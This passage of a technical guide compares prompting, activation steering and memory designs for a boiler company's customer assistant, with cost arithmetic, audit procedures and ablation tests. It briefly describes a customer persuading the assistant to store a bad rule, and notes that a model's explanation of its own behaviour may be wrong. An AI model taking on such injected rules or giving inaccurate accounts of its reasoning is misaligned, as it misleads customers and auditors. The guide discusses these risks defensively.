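Steering competes best with prompting on general tendencies such as tone. The company should still start with a written instruction, because it works with both kinds of model and takes minutes to change. The instruction needs perhaps 300 tokens and might change once a year. GPT-6 Astra would need one anyway, since OpenAI warns that the model tends towards detailed, formatted replies and may reuse the same phrases.

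To test the instruction, the company should have raters, or a judge model checked against raters, score replies for tone and for whether they answer the question. They should score the first and twentieth replies of a conversation and compare several wordings of the instruction. If the tone fades in long conversations, the simplest remedy is to repeat the instruction every few turns. If that fails, and steering the open model keeps the tone without making replies less coherent or useful, the company should switch to steering.

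An example from Miehling and colleagues shows why usefulness should be scored separately. They subtracted a sycophancy vector at layer 15 of Llama-2-7B-chat. A user who introduced herself as a renowned researcher gave her opinion and asked whether the model (A) agreed or (B) disagreed with a related claim. Without steering, the model chose A. With steering, it replied that it had no personal opinions, and the part of the reply they print chooses neither option. A reply like that is less flattering, but it would not help a customer who needs a yes or no on whether to turn off a leaking boiler.

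### Recalling facts about each customer

The boiler model and service date are exact facts, and the company already has them in a database. The customer's account number identifies the right row, so the software can copy that row into the prompt without searching by meaning. With labels and dates, the row takes about 200 tokens. When an engineer services the boiler, the company updates the row, and the next request contains the new date.

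Customers will also mention things that no database contains, such as having a newborn baby. The company can keep these in a separate file for each customer, in the customer's own words and with the date. Separate files also make it easier to show customers what the company has stored about them and to delete it on request.

The company should test the assistant with questions about facts in the record, facts that have just changed, and facts that the record doesn't contain. For the last kind, the assistant should say that it doesn't know. The company should also swap in another customer's record for some questions, to check that the answers change.

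A stateful controller would be the better choice if it could reproduce boiler models and dates as reliably with the record removed, but δ-mem's exact-match score in such a test was only 6.48%. Lei and colleagues recommend explicit consent and transparent controls over what such a memory holds, but transparent controls would be difficult to provide for a memory stored as a matrix.

### What the context costs

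The attraction of a matrix is its size. While Qwen3-4B runs, it keeps a key and a value for every token in the context. Qwen's published configuration gives 36 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer, 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number. Each token therefore takes

$$2\times36\times8\times128\times2=147{,}456\text{ bytes}$$

where the first 2 counts the key and the value. The model has 32 query heads, but they share the 8 key-value heads, or the figure would be four times as large. At this rate, 2,000 tokens take about 295 MB. δ-mem's 8×8 matrices, one per layer, take

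$$36\times8\times8\times2=4{,}608\text{ bytes}$$

or about 4.6 kB. That is 64,000 times less than the 2,000 tokens, and about a thirtieth of what a single token takes.

This comparison makes the matrix look better than it is. Most importantly, the matrix can't hold the same facts. It also works only with trained modules, whose 4.87 million parameters take another 9.7 MB, although all customers share them. And the company needs the 295 MB of working memory only during a conversation. Between conversations, it can store the 2,000 tokens as text in roughly 8 to 10 kB, about twice as much as the matrices take.

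Customers can also share much of the working memory. Suppose that the 2,000 tokens consist of 300 for tone, 1,500 for engineers' corrections and 200 for the customer's record. The first 1,800 are the same for everyone, so serving software can process them once and reuse their keys and values. For 100 conversations at the same time, separate copies would take 29.5 GB, more than three times as much as the model's weights. With sharing, the total is 3.2 GB:

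$$1{,}800\times147{,}456+100\times200\times147{,}456\approx3.2\times10^9\text{ bytes}$$

The shared text has to come first, because a token's keys and values depend on everything before it. If δ-mem processes that text with one customer's matrices loaded, its corrections change the hidden states from which later layers compute their keys and values, so those keys and values can't be reused for another customer. The company would have to process the shared text with δ-mem off and load each customer's matrices afterwards.

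With a closed model, the company sees the same trade-off in its bill. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra, $12.50 to write them to the cache and $1 to read them from it. Without caching, the 2,000 tokens cost 2 cents per request. With the shared 1,800 already in the cache, they cost 0.38 cents. The saving depends on steady traffic, since the cache lifetime is 30 minutes in OpenAI's migration advice. Google Cloud also discounts explicitly cached input by 90% on Gemini 2.5 and later models.

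A 300-token reply from GPT-6 Astra costs 1.5 cents, about four times as much as the cached context, so the company has little reason to replace its text with a matrix. This would change if every request needed a customer's whole history. Qwen3-4B's model card gives a native context of 32,768 tokens, and filling it takes 4.8 GB of memory per conversation. In that case, the company should first try retrieving the few relevant messages, and consider a controller only for general patterns in the rest.

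### Learning from corrections

An engineer's correction is usually an exact rule with a limited scope, such as "On sealed systems, if the pressure is below 1 bar, explain how to top it up before offering a visit." New corrections arrive every week and apply to all customers. A shared list of separate entries suits them because the company can add or withdraw one without rewriting the others. The whole list is 1,500 tokens, so it fits in the prompt and there is no need for a search, which could miss the relevant rule.

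The assistant can draft an entry from the engineer's message, but the engineer should approve it. Anthropic's memory stores can enforce this. A session can have up to eight stores, and the file system rejects writes to any store the developer attached as read-only. The company could attach the approved corrections as read-only and the customer's own file as writable. If a customer then persuaded the assistant to record a bad rule, it could affect only that customer's later conversations.

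Models often apply notes too broadly, so the company needs one set of new test cases that the rule covers and another set of cases just outside it, such as a customer with low pressure in a tank-fed system. A good correction improves answers in the first set and doesn't change those in the second. Entries can also conflict. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is more sensitive to instructions in files than earlier models, and that unclear or conflicting guidance may make it stop work early. OpenAI strongly recommends auditing such files.

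A different method would be better if the corrections expressed one tendency. Suppose 40 of them amount to "offer fewer visits", and the assistant improves on the corrected cases but not on new ones. Adding a 41st would probably not help. The company should replace the 40 corrections with one general instruction, perhaps found by a prompt search that uses the corrected cases as its development set. If that also failed, the company could train a controller or a LoRA adapter for the open model.

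### Finding out why the advice changed

Suppose the assistant offers far more visits in May than in April. The auditor first needs a list of what changed between the two months. In Anthropic's memory stores, every edit creates a version that records who made the edit. These versions remain when someone deletes the memory, but Anthropic may remove them after 30 days, except for recent versions of memories that still exist. An auditor who comes once a quarter could miss a rule added and deleted between audits, so the company should export the history regularly. With the memory tool, the company keeps the files itself and has to build its own version history.

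Customers' deletion rights can conflict with the audit. Anthropic lets a developer redact an old version, which removes the text but keeps the record of who changed it and when. The auditor can then see that a change happened but can't test its effect.

The company also needs to log each complete prompt, any search results and the name of the model. Even then, part of the state may stay hidden with OpenAI's models, because a developer can carry a model's reasoning from one turn to the next but receives it only in encrypted form. The auditor could replay a conversation if the company had kept the encrypted items, but could not read them.

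To find the cause, the auditor would rerun May's messages with April's version of one part at a time. For a quicker lead, OpenAI suggests instructing the model to name the file and quote the instruction that made it pause or change direction. The model's explanation may be wrong, so the auditor should remove the quoted instruction and check whether the behaviour disappears.

The model itself might also have changed. The company can check by sending it a fixed set of questions every week without the corrections and customer records. If the share of these replies that offer a visit also rises, the memory is not the only cause. A company that runs Qwen3-4B itself can rule out a model change directly by keeping a copy of the weights. If the auditor must be able to reproduce old answers years later, that alone could justify choosing the open model, since a provider may retire a closed one.

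### Chaining controls on one model

For three of the needs, the company's first choice is text, and for the fourth it is records and reruns. If it runs the open model and the instruction proves too weak, it can add controls on hidden states and output. AI Steerability 360, the toolkit by Miehling and colleagues, chains such controls in a "steering pipeline". The developer creates the controls and attaches them to a model as a list. Calling `steer()` does any training, such as computing a steering vector, and calling `generate()` produces answers with all the controls active.

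In the company's case, the chain could have three links:

1. An input control adds the tone instruction, the corrections and the customer's record to the prompt.
2. A state control called PASTA changes the attention in selected heads, so that the tone instruction gets a larger share and the rest of the prompt a smaller one.
3. An output control called DeAL looks ahead along several possible continuations and selects those that score best on a chosen measure, such as a tone score.

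Suppose an instruction gets 10% of a head's attention. If PASTA makes its weight five times as large relative to the rest, its share rises to $0.5/(0.5+0.9)$, or 36%. Miehling and colleagues tried PASTA strengths from 5 to 30 with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on IFEval. Settings around 10 to 15 worked best, and beyond them the model followed fewer instructions and its answers got worse.

They also combined PASTA with DeAL on TruthfulQA, and this could give a better trade-off between truthful and informative answers than either control alone. They hypothesize that PASTA gives DeAL a more varied set of continuations to choose from. The model they tested is small and old, so the company would have to repeat the test on its own model.

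The toolkit divides a method for steering hidden states into an estimator that computes the vector, a selector that chooses the layers, a transform that changes the hidden states, and a gate that turns the change on or off at each step. It would also be sensible to record the version of the vector, the layers, the strength, and when the gate was open in an audit log. The toolkit currently relies on Hugging Face's software, which is much slower than specialised serving systems such as vLLM, so it is better suited to choosing a combination than to serving thousands of customers.

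### Switching each part off

To find out which parts of the combined system contribute, the company can run the same test messages with each part off in turn, after deciding what should happen:

| Part switched off | What should get worse | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Tone instruction | Tone scores | Facts about the customer, technical advice |
| Customer's record | Answers about the customer's own boiler | Tone, general advice |
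| Corrections | Cases that the corrections cover | Tone, cases just outside their scope |

Any unexpected result needs an explanation. If answers about the customer's boiler stay correct without the record, the test messages probably reveal the facts. If the assistant handles cases just outside the corrections' scope better with the corrections off, it has been applying them too broadly.

All the runs should start from copies of the same files, with writing disabled. Otherwise the assistant would add different notes in each run, and comparisons would mix the effect of removing a part with the effect of those notes. A second, longer test with writing enabled can show whether a part influences what the assistant stores. For example, an instruction to be reassuring might lead it to leave complaints out of a customer's file.

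As with duplicate notes, switching off one part at a time can underestimate parts that do the same job. δ-mem provides an example, because Lei and colleagues also tested it with only its query correction or only its output correction. These are the averages of the HotpotQA and LoCoMo scores for Qwen3-4B:

| | No output correction | Output correction |
|---|---|---|
| No query correction | 41.57 | 47.05 |
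| Query correction | 44.51 | 47.97 |

Compared with the full version, leaving out the query correction costs 0.92 points and leaving out the output correction costs 3.46. Together that is 4.38 points, but leaving out both costs 6.40. The difference is the interaction between the two parts:

$$I=A_{\text{both}}-A_{\text{query}}-A_{\text{output}}+A_{\text{neither}}=47.97-44.51-47.05+41.57=-2.02$$

A negative $I$ means the parts overlap, so each can partly make up for the other's absence. A positive $I$ means they work better together than you would expect from their separate effects. To calculate $I$, the company has to test each part alone, both together and neither.

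With three parts there are eight combinations, few enough to test them all. Some may be impossible. In the toolkit's chain, PASTA has nothing to emphasise without the instruction in the prompt, which leaves six. The toolkit's benchmark takes a named list of controls for each version, so the whole test is short to write:

```
steering_pipelines = {
    "nothing":            [],
    "prompt":             [prompt],
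    "search":             [deal],
    "prompt, attention":  [prompt, pasta],
    "prompt, search":     [prompt, deal],
    "everything":         [prompt, pasta, deal],
}
```

The company should run each version several times and score tone, facts, advice and cost separately. If adding PASTA improves none of these, with or without DeAL, the company should leave it out, because it would slow down the replies and give the auditor another setting to check.
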